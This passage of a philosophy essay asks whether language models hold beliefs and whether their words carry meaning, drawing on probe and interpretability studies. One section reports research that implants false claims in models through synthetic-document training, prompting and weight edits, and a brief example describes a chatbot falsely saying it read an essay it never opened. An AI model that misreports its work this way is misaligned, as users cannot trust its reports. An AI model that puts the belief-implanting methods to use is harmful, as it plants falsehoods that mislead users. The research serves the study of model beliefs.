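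In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue for a further requirement, that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with merely imagining it. In a model trained only to predict text, the standard is how well a state helps to capture the text, so even accurate internal representations of the world would not be beliefs. Like Williams, they think that feedback that rewards true answers can change this.

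In reply to a similar argument, Herrmann and Levinstein say that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. Natural selection favoured humans for leaving descendants, yet we track the truth about many things. The two sides disagree about whether tracking the truth as a means is enough for belief. This disagreement matters less for chatbots, because their developers usually reward true answers.

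### Probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activation vectors. The probes did well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none of the statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

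A probe that detected whether "penguins" and "fly" belong together would fail in this way on negated sentences, because "not" reverses the truth of a sentence without changing what it is about. Collin Burns and colleagues had trained probes to look for coherence instead of known answers, and those probes failed on negated sentences too.

Later work suggests that part of the problem was the choice of layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fitted probes to plain factual statements at each layer of a model. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. From layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on plain statements, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored about 0 on negated ones, which means they ranked nearly every pair backwards. In the middle layers they worked on both kinds of statement. The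 model apparently takes several layers to process how "not" changes a sentence.

Representing truth may also require more than one direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds on a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that models use one direction for truth and another for whether a sentence is negated. In the small models it studied, a single direction captured less of the available information when the model had learned fewer of the facts.

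Wording can't explain how well some published probes score on negated sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probes by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark with a decoder trained on the words alone. After training on plain and negated sentences about cities, the decoder scored 0.50 on negated sentences about Spanish translations, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 in two models.

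The probes did much worse when they moved from "larger than" sentences to "smaller than" ones. The decoder got every answer wrong, as it would if it had learned to label a sentence true when the bigger number comes first. The probe for a model with 13 billion weights got only 7 per cent right, so it had probably learned something similar. The probe for a model with 70 billion weights got 55 per cent right.

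It is therefore still doubtful whether models represent truth uniformly across subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work for only a few. Its probes transferred well between most kinds of truth but failed when a model told users what they wanted to hear.

A probe can also rank statements well but detect true ones poorly. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction to one model and applied it to 15 retrained versions of that model. The direction typically ranked a true statement above a false one 96 per cent of the time. But with a cut-off strict enough to pass only 1 per cent of false statements, it typically passed half of the true ones.

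All these probes test for a tag on whole statements, which one would expect of explicit beliefs. Othello-GPT's inner board is closer to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean by implicit belief. It meets the criteria of accuracy and use, although nothing suggests that the network also tags the board as true. The only criterion it fails badly is uniformity, since it concerns a single game. If uniformity matters little for implicit belief, the board is a better candidate than any truth direction. But the network uses the board only to predict moves, so by Stich's standard it would be a subdoxastic state.

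### Implanting false claims

When a probe identifies true statements, we can't easily tell whether it has found what the model accepts or just information about the facts. We can check by testing the probe on a false claim that the model has come to accept, which a probe for belief should classify as true.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Nine contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity weakens with the cube of distance or that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Five were technical, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The other ten concerned events shortly before or after the end of the model's training data. They compared three methods:

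- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before the conversation, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- **Direct editing.** A technique called AlphaEdit changed the weights in one layer so that, for instance, the model would link cake baking with 450°F.
- **Synthetic documents.** The researchers trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The generated texts averaged about 500 tokens each.

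To test generality, researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F, without mentioning it. A model that accepts the claim should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven and allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.

To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had it criticise a passage containing the claim and debate a second model over four turns. Finally, they fitted a truth probe to 200 unrelated statements and applied it to the claims.

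| Method | Used the claim in related tasks | Kept to it under challenge | Truth probe read it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often gave it up | Usually |
| Direct editing | Seldom | Seldom | Less often |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

The results from prompting show why one test isn't enough. The prompted model applied the claims and even passed the probe test, but often abandoned them when challenged. After training on documents, the model would defend a claim with details from the invented background story. More thinking time made little difference. In a separate test, a reasoning model switched sides partway through its answer in at most 10 per cent of cases.

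In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that could expose the false claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes caught most of the false claims. Among the false claims implanted through documents, they missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before it ended.

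Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief. Their documents used words expressing surprise unusually often, and the probe's direction partly tracked whether something was normal or surprising. The implanted claims might have stood out for that reason.

Synthetic documents generally succeeded, and the main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as the error when asked to criticise a passage. Such claims also needed a wider variety of documents. For a claim about a fictitious custom in computer programming, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered belief from 80 to 50 per cent. The same cut had little effect on belief in more plausible claims.

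The probability that the original model assigned to a claim predicted well whether the modified model would adopt it. On most measures, it accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation between claims. This is probably because a false law of gravity conflicts with much of what the model has learned about orbits, tides and satellites, whereas few other facts depend on how Kansas voted in a 2022 referendum, the subject of another claim. Human beliefs also resist change more when much else depends on them, so the model's failure to adopt the false law is some evidence that its states resemble beliefs.

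Some experiments with synthetic documents have had narrower effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of their answers to direct questions, but not how they carried out related tasks. By the criterion of use, the models did not acquire beliefs about these topics.

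### One number behind sixteen answers

We can also study beliefs without looking inside a model. One view, summarised by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, is that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. This view is close to dispositionalism.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) based a test on this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

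For each case, they asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Three were about how probable something was, and 13 required a yes-or-no decision, sometimes about a bet. A bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease is above 10 per cent. Likewise, if missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, testing the patient is worthwhile above 10 per cent. If a model's probability is 15 per cent, its answer to both questions should be yes. Its answer should be no if the bet wins only four points for the same possible loss, because that bet breaks even at 20 per cent.

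Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single degree of belief, $z$, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision $j$, they modelled the chance of a yes as

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$. The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ describe how the model responds to that question, and stay the same from case to case. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely.

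They then inferred $z$ from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For capable models, the predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also remained accurate for kinds of decisions and whole domains that were not used to fit the formula.

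Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to accept an equivalent choice worded differently. The strongest model showed little of this inconsistency.

On a behavioural account, these results are good evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about the matters in question, but they don't show what produces the behaviour. If 16 competent doctors each answered one of the questions about every patient, a single number per patient would probably predict their answers well too, because they would all be responding to the same symptoms. Yet no single state would produce all 16 answers. A model might also work out each answer separately from the patient's record. To test this, researchers could look for a direction that tracks $z$, edit the vectors along it, and see whether all 16 answers shift together.

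The results also raise a problem for calling these beliefs *implicit*. In the best models, the probability a model stated when asked had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the inferred $z$. In weaker models, the stated probability was a worse guide, but $z$ also predicted less. The models that behave most as if they had beliefs are thus also the best at stating them, much as Sita's competence with "bat" was evidence of a belief she could put into words.

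### What would hold the belief?

It is harder to say who the believer is when a language model believes something, if it ever does, than when a typist does, because a single network can run thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each. Smolin and Wilder mention three candidates for the believer: the network, the network together with the text of one conversation, and the network while it plays a particular character.

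The claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted through documents seem to belong to the network, since they are in its weights and therefore present at the start of every conversation. Although all the documents were in English, the claims also appeared in answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

Other states last only as long as a conversation. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make the small model Qwen3-8B accept any claim they put in a labelled slot in its instructions. They counted a response as a success only if it relied on the claim without citing the instructions. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9 per cent of the time. They then trained it on documents about 10,000 other false claims, each with its claim in the slot, and it succeeded 86 per cent of the time with claims it had never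 seen. They also read words from the model's middle layers and found little sign that it represented the new claims as false.

The new claims weren't in the weights, and a conversation without them in the slot would show no trace of them. Training gave the model a disposition to accept such claims. If anything believed a particular claim, it was the model during a conversation with that claim in the slot. The belief was rather weak, however, since the model gave it up under pressure more readily than a model trained on documents about that one claim did.

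Reasoning can make conversations differ even when they start from the same text. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and, after each stretch of reasoning, asked repeatedly for a probability. About half the variation in the answers depended on which stretch came before. Answers given after one stretch still helped predict those given after another, presumably because the network was the same. It seems reasonable to attribute the beliefs that nearly all conversations share to the network, and the conclusions reached in a single conversation to that conversation.

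It is hard to tell what a language model believes because it can play a character, acting on a claim while only pretending to accept it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this problem also applies to implanted beliefs, since researchers must check them with the same tests they would use for any other belief.

Slocum and colleagues tried to distinguish believing a claim from pretending to believe it. When they told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions, but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then trained a model on conversations whose instructions called the claim false and told the model to pretend otherwise. Without those instructions, it no longer acted as if the claim were true. Labelling the training documents as false had a much smaller effect, and only on claims that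 contradicted basic knowledge.

They suggest that training on pretence changed how the model plays a role without changing its usual truthful character. But if a chatbot's usual behaviour is also a character, the claims that survive scrutiny might belong to that character rather than to the network. One test would be to ask a model trained on the cubic law of gravity to play a physicist who accepts the ordinary law. If the truth probe still classified the cubic law as true while the model argued against it in that role, that would be a reason to attribute the belief to the network. If the probe's output changed with the role, it would be more plausible to attribute the belief to the character.

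## Can a language model's inner units give its words meaning?

Suppose that a chatbot has inner units that represent Poland and Warsaw, and that it believes Warsaw is the capital. When it prints "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", we can still ask whether the printed words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that they don't. Their argument has two premises:

- Words mean something on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions to communicate and suitable beliefs about what the words mean. Both may be implicit.
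- Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.

It follows that everything a language model prints is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare it to a trail that an ant leaves in the sand and that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window". A reader might take the trail to be about an animal or about sports equipment, but would agree that the ant hadn't said anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning the reader supplies "ersatz", and think that readers supply it for chatbots too. Readers can often learn a lot by treating the output as if a competent speaker had written it.

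### Does meaning need intentions?

If Sita says "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", either Frank used the briefcase as a weapon or the boy was holding it. If she says that Malik, who is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, is quite tall, this is true compared with other five-year-olds but false compared with people in general. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the speaker's intention determines what she has said in each case. They add that if Sita couldn't tell which kind of bat was in the window, it would be odd for her to say flatly that a bat was stuck there.

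They then extend the argument to words with only one meaning. A string of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and its meaning in each is a matter of convention. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. Using a word with a definite meaning requires following one set of conventions rather than another, and they think only something with beliefs and intentions can do that.

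The intentions can be simple. On this account, an implicit intention is a connection between an inner representation and behaviour. For example, Sita intends to communicate that a bat is stuck in the window if her thought that it is stuck there explains why she says so.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that even people's words don't need such intentions to be meaningful. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue. She has said something false and loses the point, although she never intended to say anything about rats. If her intention determined what she said, "rats" would mean cats, or nothing at all, and neither seems right.

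Stone and Stojnić hold that which word a person has used depends on the process that produced it. Psychologists describe a mental lexicon in which related words compete for selection, and a slip occurs when the wrong one is selected. The contestant used the word that was selected. This also explains why Sita says something false when she mistakes a cricket bat in the window for the animal. She is mistaken about the object, and her mind selected the word for the animal. Selection therefore explains both the case that Hattiangadi and Schoubye use to show that intentions matter and a case that intentions don't explain.

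Stone and Stojnić extend their view to pronouns with an example from Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though the speaker obviously means Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that rules of language assign the pronoun to Reagan, because the two clauses draw a parallel and Reagan is the object of the first.

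This is less decisive than the slip of the tongue. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" can draw a parallel, in which case Liz poked Stanley, or describe a result, in which case she poked Phil. Even if a rule determines who "him" refers to once we know how the clauses connect, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the speaker's intention determines how they connect.

### Tokens and words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case that models lack the right beliefs with tokens, the units into which a program called a tokeniser splits text. The tokeniser chooses tokens by how often they occur, not by what they mean. In English, for example, "ee" is likely to be a token and "aa" isn't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model has no information about which units are meaningful.

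People face a similar problem with speech. "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound the same, as Stone and Stojnić point out, so a listener has to infer where the words begin and end. A model might likewise recover words from tokens.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that a model normally receives whole and split them into pieces, then compared the model's late-layer vector for the last piece with its vector for the unsplit word. Only some splits gave similar results. After "ad" + "vanced", a 32-layer Llama 2 model predicted almost the same next words as after "advanced". But after "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

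Busigin and Pinter paired words with the same ending to find out where the model combines a word's pieces. The model recovered "poor" well from "po" + "or", but recovered "error" badly from "err" + "or". They copied the information that second-layer attention brought to "or" in "po" + "or", and inserted it while the model read "err" + "or". This made the later vector for "or" much more like the vector for "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, the change closed 53 per cent of the gap on average. The second layer's feed-forward network then combines the information from attention with the last piece.

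The same two steps occurred in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, within roughly the first third of the layers. But their method compares each split word with an unsplit version, so it can't test words that are always split, which the objection most concerns. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) included such words, and could not recover 23 per cent of multi-token words from the vectors for their last tokens. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to assemble the beginning of a word before the whole.

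A model therefore seems to have inner units for most words, even though its tokeniser splits many of them into pieces. For those words, this answers the objection about tokens, but it doesn't show that the model knows what they mean.

### One vector for two kinds of bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true only of the vector the model looks up at the start. As with "London", later layers can give the word a different vector in each context, and *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) makes the same point about the senses of "bank".

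Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tracked ambiguous words through three language models. For each word, they measured the cosine distance between its vectors in two sentences that used it in different senses. This distance is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In a separate test, they inserted the word's vector from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next words then matched those for the sentence the vector came from.

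The table gives their results for words with unrelated meanings. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models, and the ranges cover swaps in both directions.

| Model | Layers | Distance between the vectors | Likely next words matched after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Early | 0.07 | 34% |
| | Middle | 0.22 | 77–79% |
| | Late | 0.17 | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Early | 0.48 | 28–34% |
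| | Middle | 0.55 | 73–78% |
| | Late | 0.48 | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Early | 0.38 | 23–24% |
| | Middle | 0.63 | 66–69% |
| | Late | 0.42 | 95% |

The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers. In later layers they moved closer together, although the predictions based on them grew more different. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers still distinguish the senses, in a way that cosine distance does not fully measure.

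The late swaps are weaker evidence than they look, because a model computes its prediction from the last of these vectors, so a swap near the end was almost bound to change the prediction. The swaps in the middle layers are more informative, but they carry over everything the vector contains about the earlier words, including much that is unrelated to the sense of "bank".

The distances have a similar problem. These models process text from left to right, so in one of the test sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", the vector for "bank" can reflect only the word "The" before it. Scott and colleagues compared the distances with those for words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the distance was 0.55 for words with two senses and 0.22 for words in the reordered sentences. But reordering keeps the surrounding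 words the same, so a better comparison would use one sense of "bank" in two quite different sentences.

A 2024 study by Proietti and colleagues, which Scott and colleagues cite, helps fill this gap. It found that a word's vectors cluster together when its senses are similar. It is therefore fairly safe to say that models have different inner states for the two kinds of bat when the context distinguishes them, even though the word starts with a single vector.

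When a model itself prints "bat", the relevant vector is the one just before the word, because that vector leads the model to print it. After a question about flying mammals, this vector will presumably reflect the question. But if a model begins a text with "A bat is stuck in the window", there may be nothing inside the model that determines which kind of bat the sentence is about.

### Training, chance and proteins

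Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that training teaches a model only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has must be about which tokens go together. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) similarly held that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. But the task a system learns doesn't determine which inner states it uses to perform it. Othello-GPT learned only to predict moves, yet it developed an internal representation of the board that its predictions depend on.

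The training objective matters to accounts on which inner states get their functions from their history. On Williams's view, a model trained only on prediction has the task of producing probable text, even if it is out of date. But developers also train chatbots on feedback that rewards whole answers, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye wrongly treat this as more training to predict the next token in a dataset.

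They also contrast how Sita and a language model would answer someone who asks the way from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita remembers which train goes there and puts this into words. They say the model has no memories of either place, only of how often sequences such as "Ja", "ck", "son" occur with other tokens. The experiments on capital cities count against this description, since a single copied update could map several countries to their capitals, which looks more like a stored relation than a list of token sequences.

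A model's choice of words is also partly random. When an engineer sets the model's "temperature" above zero, it sometimes picks a token other than the most probable one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that Sita might choose among several wordings, but all of them would express the same belief, whereas a model's options can include contradictory answers. This can make a model's answers unreliable, but it is a poor reason to call them meaningless. If randomness were what made them meaningless, an engineer could give them meaning by setting the temperature to zero.

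Finally, Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that networks with the same architecture can process images, brain scans or proteins. They say that nothing available to a network indicates whether its vectors encode language or the brain activity of a fish. But a neuron's electrical pulses aren't labeled either, and pulses from the eye are similar to those from the ear. What a neuron represents presumably depends on its connections, its history and its use. Likewise, a network trained on proteins has very different weights from one trained on English, even if they share an architecture.

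The objection also sets too high a standard. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a child can use words competently without having the concept of meaning. If Sita need not learn from her inner units that they correspond to words, it is unfair to require a model to learn this from its vectors.

None of these reasons shows that a model lacks the implicit attitudes they describe. If a model's vectors are about Poland and Warsaw and explain why it prints "Warsaw", the model nearly meets their own definition of an implicit intention. The case against its having one then depends mainly on whether the vectors have such content, which is the problem of vector grounding.

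### Can words inherit their meaning?

Several philosophers think that a model's words could mean something even if its vectors represented nothing. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that the texts a model learns from contain words with histories of meaningful use. On their view, a person can refer to Peano because they picked up the name from people who use it for him, and a model can do the same through the texts it learns from.

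Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer by citing Saul Kripke, a founder of this approach to names, who said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the person it already refers to. Kripke said he wouldn't meet this condition himself if he heard "Napoleon" and gave the name to his pet aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very slight, perhaps only to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye insist that such a general intention isn't enough, because it wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of bat.

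However, Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't mention a separate act of intending when they explain why Lucy defers to the website. They say she defers because she acquired her concept of Peano by reading the page, and because that concept now explains her use of the name. A model also acquires its vectors for "Peano" from texts, and those vectors affect when it prints the name. The remaining difference is that Lucy has a concept, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need an independent reason to say that the model has none.

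Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* also uses Kripke's theory to argue that models refer. Green's reply, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model joins the chain of speakers who pass on a name, but holds that the intentions of the model's designers can give its outputs meaning. Designers' intentions could explain the meaning of a railway station sign, whose designers decided what each message should say. But Stone and Stojnić point out that no designer decides what a chatbot's "those pieces" refers to in a particular conversation.

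Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a name in a system refers to the dominant causal source of the information the system associates with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has one vector for the name. If most of the training text that uses the name is about a famous boxer, the proposal implies that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer.

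This would be a serious problem if the model had only its starting vector, but the vectors in later layers vary with context. Their other objection, that not every effect represents its cause, is stronger. To answer it, Cappelen and Dever would have to add a condition, such as a history of selection for carrying information about Peano.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a language model's words could instead get their meaning from the texts it was trained on. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, although the photocopier intends nothing. Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald suggest that these could still get their meaning this way, because training makes the model sensitive to whether people could understand what it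 produces.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that if "understand" means only that someone could read the string according to some possible language, any string counts as understandable. They add that if it means agreeing with the producer's interpretation, no output counts, because the model has no interpretation. Their reply leaves out the most natural reading, that someone can understand the sentence according to the conventions of English, which exist whether or not the model interprets anything.

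They also imagine a language, English*, with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same strings as one trained on English, so the model can't be sensitive to what the words mean. But it is hard to hold the statistics fixed. If "north" and "south" swapped meanings and the world stayed the same, people would write that Oslo is south of Rome, and the texts would change.

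Even if the two sets of texts could match, the example wouldn't show that the outputs mean nothing. Speakers of English* would understand the outputs of the model trained on their texts. On the view that words get their meaning from a community, the outputs of two identical models can have different meanings because the models learned from different communities.

Lederman and Mahowald think new names are a harder problem for the copying view. Stone and Stojnić describe a case in which GPT-4 was asked to rename a real historical figure. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but the model can't have inherited it. One explanation is that the model has beliefs and intentions, which it could have if supposing so explains its behaviour well. Stone and Stojnić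 think this explanation is unnecessary. They say that if a friend meant to describe Paul Barras but wrote the same text by mistake, the text would still be about Robespierre.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill look for meaning in how words relate to one another. For them, "and" means conjunction if its user moves from "A" and "B" to "A and B", and from "A and B" to each of its parts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that, as the AND-gate shows, these rules describe conjunction only if A and B stand for propositions, and a model's outputs don't express any. They are right that A and B must have content first, but that gives no independent reason to deny that models mean conjunction. If "Warsaw is in Poland" gets its content some other way, the model's use of "and" could mean conjunction.

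According to Reynolds's summary, Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) also argues that we should not look to intentions to explain reference. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes meaning that depends on a speaker's state of mind from meaning that comes with the language the speaker uses. On Pepp's account, human speech has both kinds, but a model's words have only the second.

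According to Reynolds, Grindrod holds that facts about linguistic practice can determine what words mean even when the facts needed for mental content are missing. Attah goes further and rejects both of the sceptics' premises, that meaning requires communicative intentions and that models lack them.

### Content, belief and meaning

Participants in the debate conflate three conclusions: that a model's inner units have content, that the model has beliefs about what words mean, and that its outputs have meaning. Some simpler cases show that one of these can be true without another.

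| Case | Do inner units have content? | Are there beliefs about what words mean? | Do the words produced have meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rat finds its way to food | Yes | No | It produces no words |
| An automatic station sign announces a delay | No | No | Yes |
| Rudolfo the alien lawyer speaks, with nothing like a map or sentence in his head | No | Yes, for a dispositionalist | Yes |
| The typist falls asleep on her keyboard and it happens to print "bat" | Yes | Yes | No |

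The rat's place cells may represent an arena although the rat knows no words, so showing that a model's vectors represent Poland wouldn't show that the model has beliefs about the word "Poland". The station sign has no inner representations or beliefs about words, but its messages have meaning because people designed them. The sleeping typist knows what "bat" means, but that knowledge played no part in producing the letters. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say she had no intention to communicate, and Stone and Stojnić would say her mind didn't select a word.

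Denying one conclusion therefore doesn't refute the others. Bender and Koller's octopus may have no internal states about coconuts, but its messages could still be about coconuts if meaning comes from the community. Someone who accepts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise could agree that a model's vectors are about bats and still call its output meaningless if the vectors didn't explain its word choice in the right way.

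The meaning of a sentence differs from what its producer means by it. Stone and Stojnić defend only the claim that chatbots' sentences have meaning. If a chatbot prints "I read every word of your essay" without opening the file, the sentence is false, so it must have a meaning. But it doesn't follow that the chatbot meant anything by it or intended to deceive anyone.

Inner units could still have a role even if the language community supplies the meanings. English has two words "bat", and something must determine which one a model has used. Stone and Stojnić's account of slips suggests that this depends on which word the model selects. The model's states can determine this without being about animals or cricket, as long as they differ systematically between the two words and help to cause its output.

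Researchers could test whether models select words in this way. They could have a model write a story in which either kind of bat would fit, change the model's inner state just before it prints "bat", and see whether the change affects whether the story goes on to mention wings or wickets. If the effect was reliable, the inner state would determine which word the model had used, but that word's meaning would still come from English speakers.
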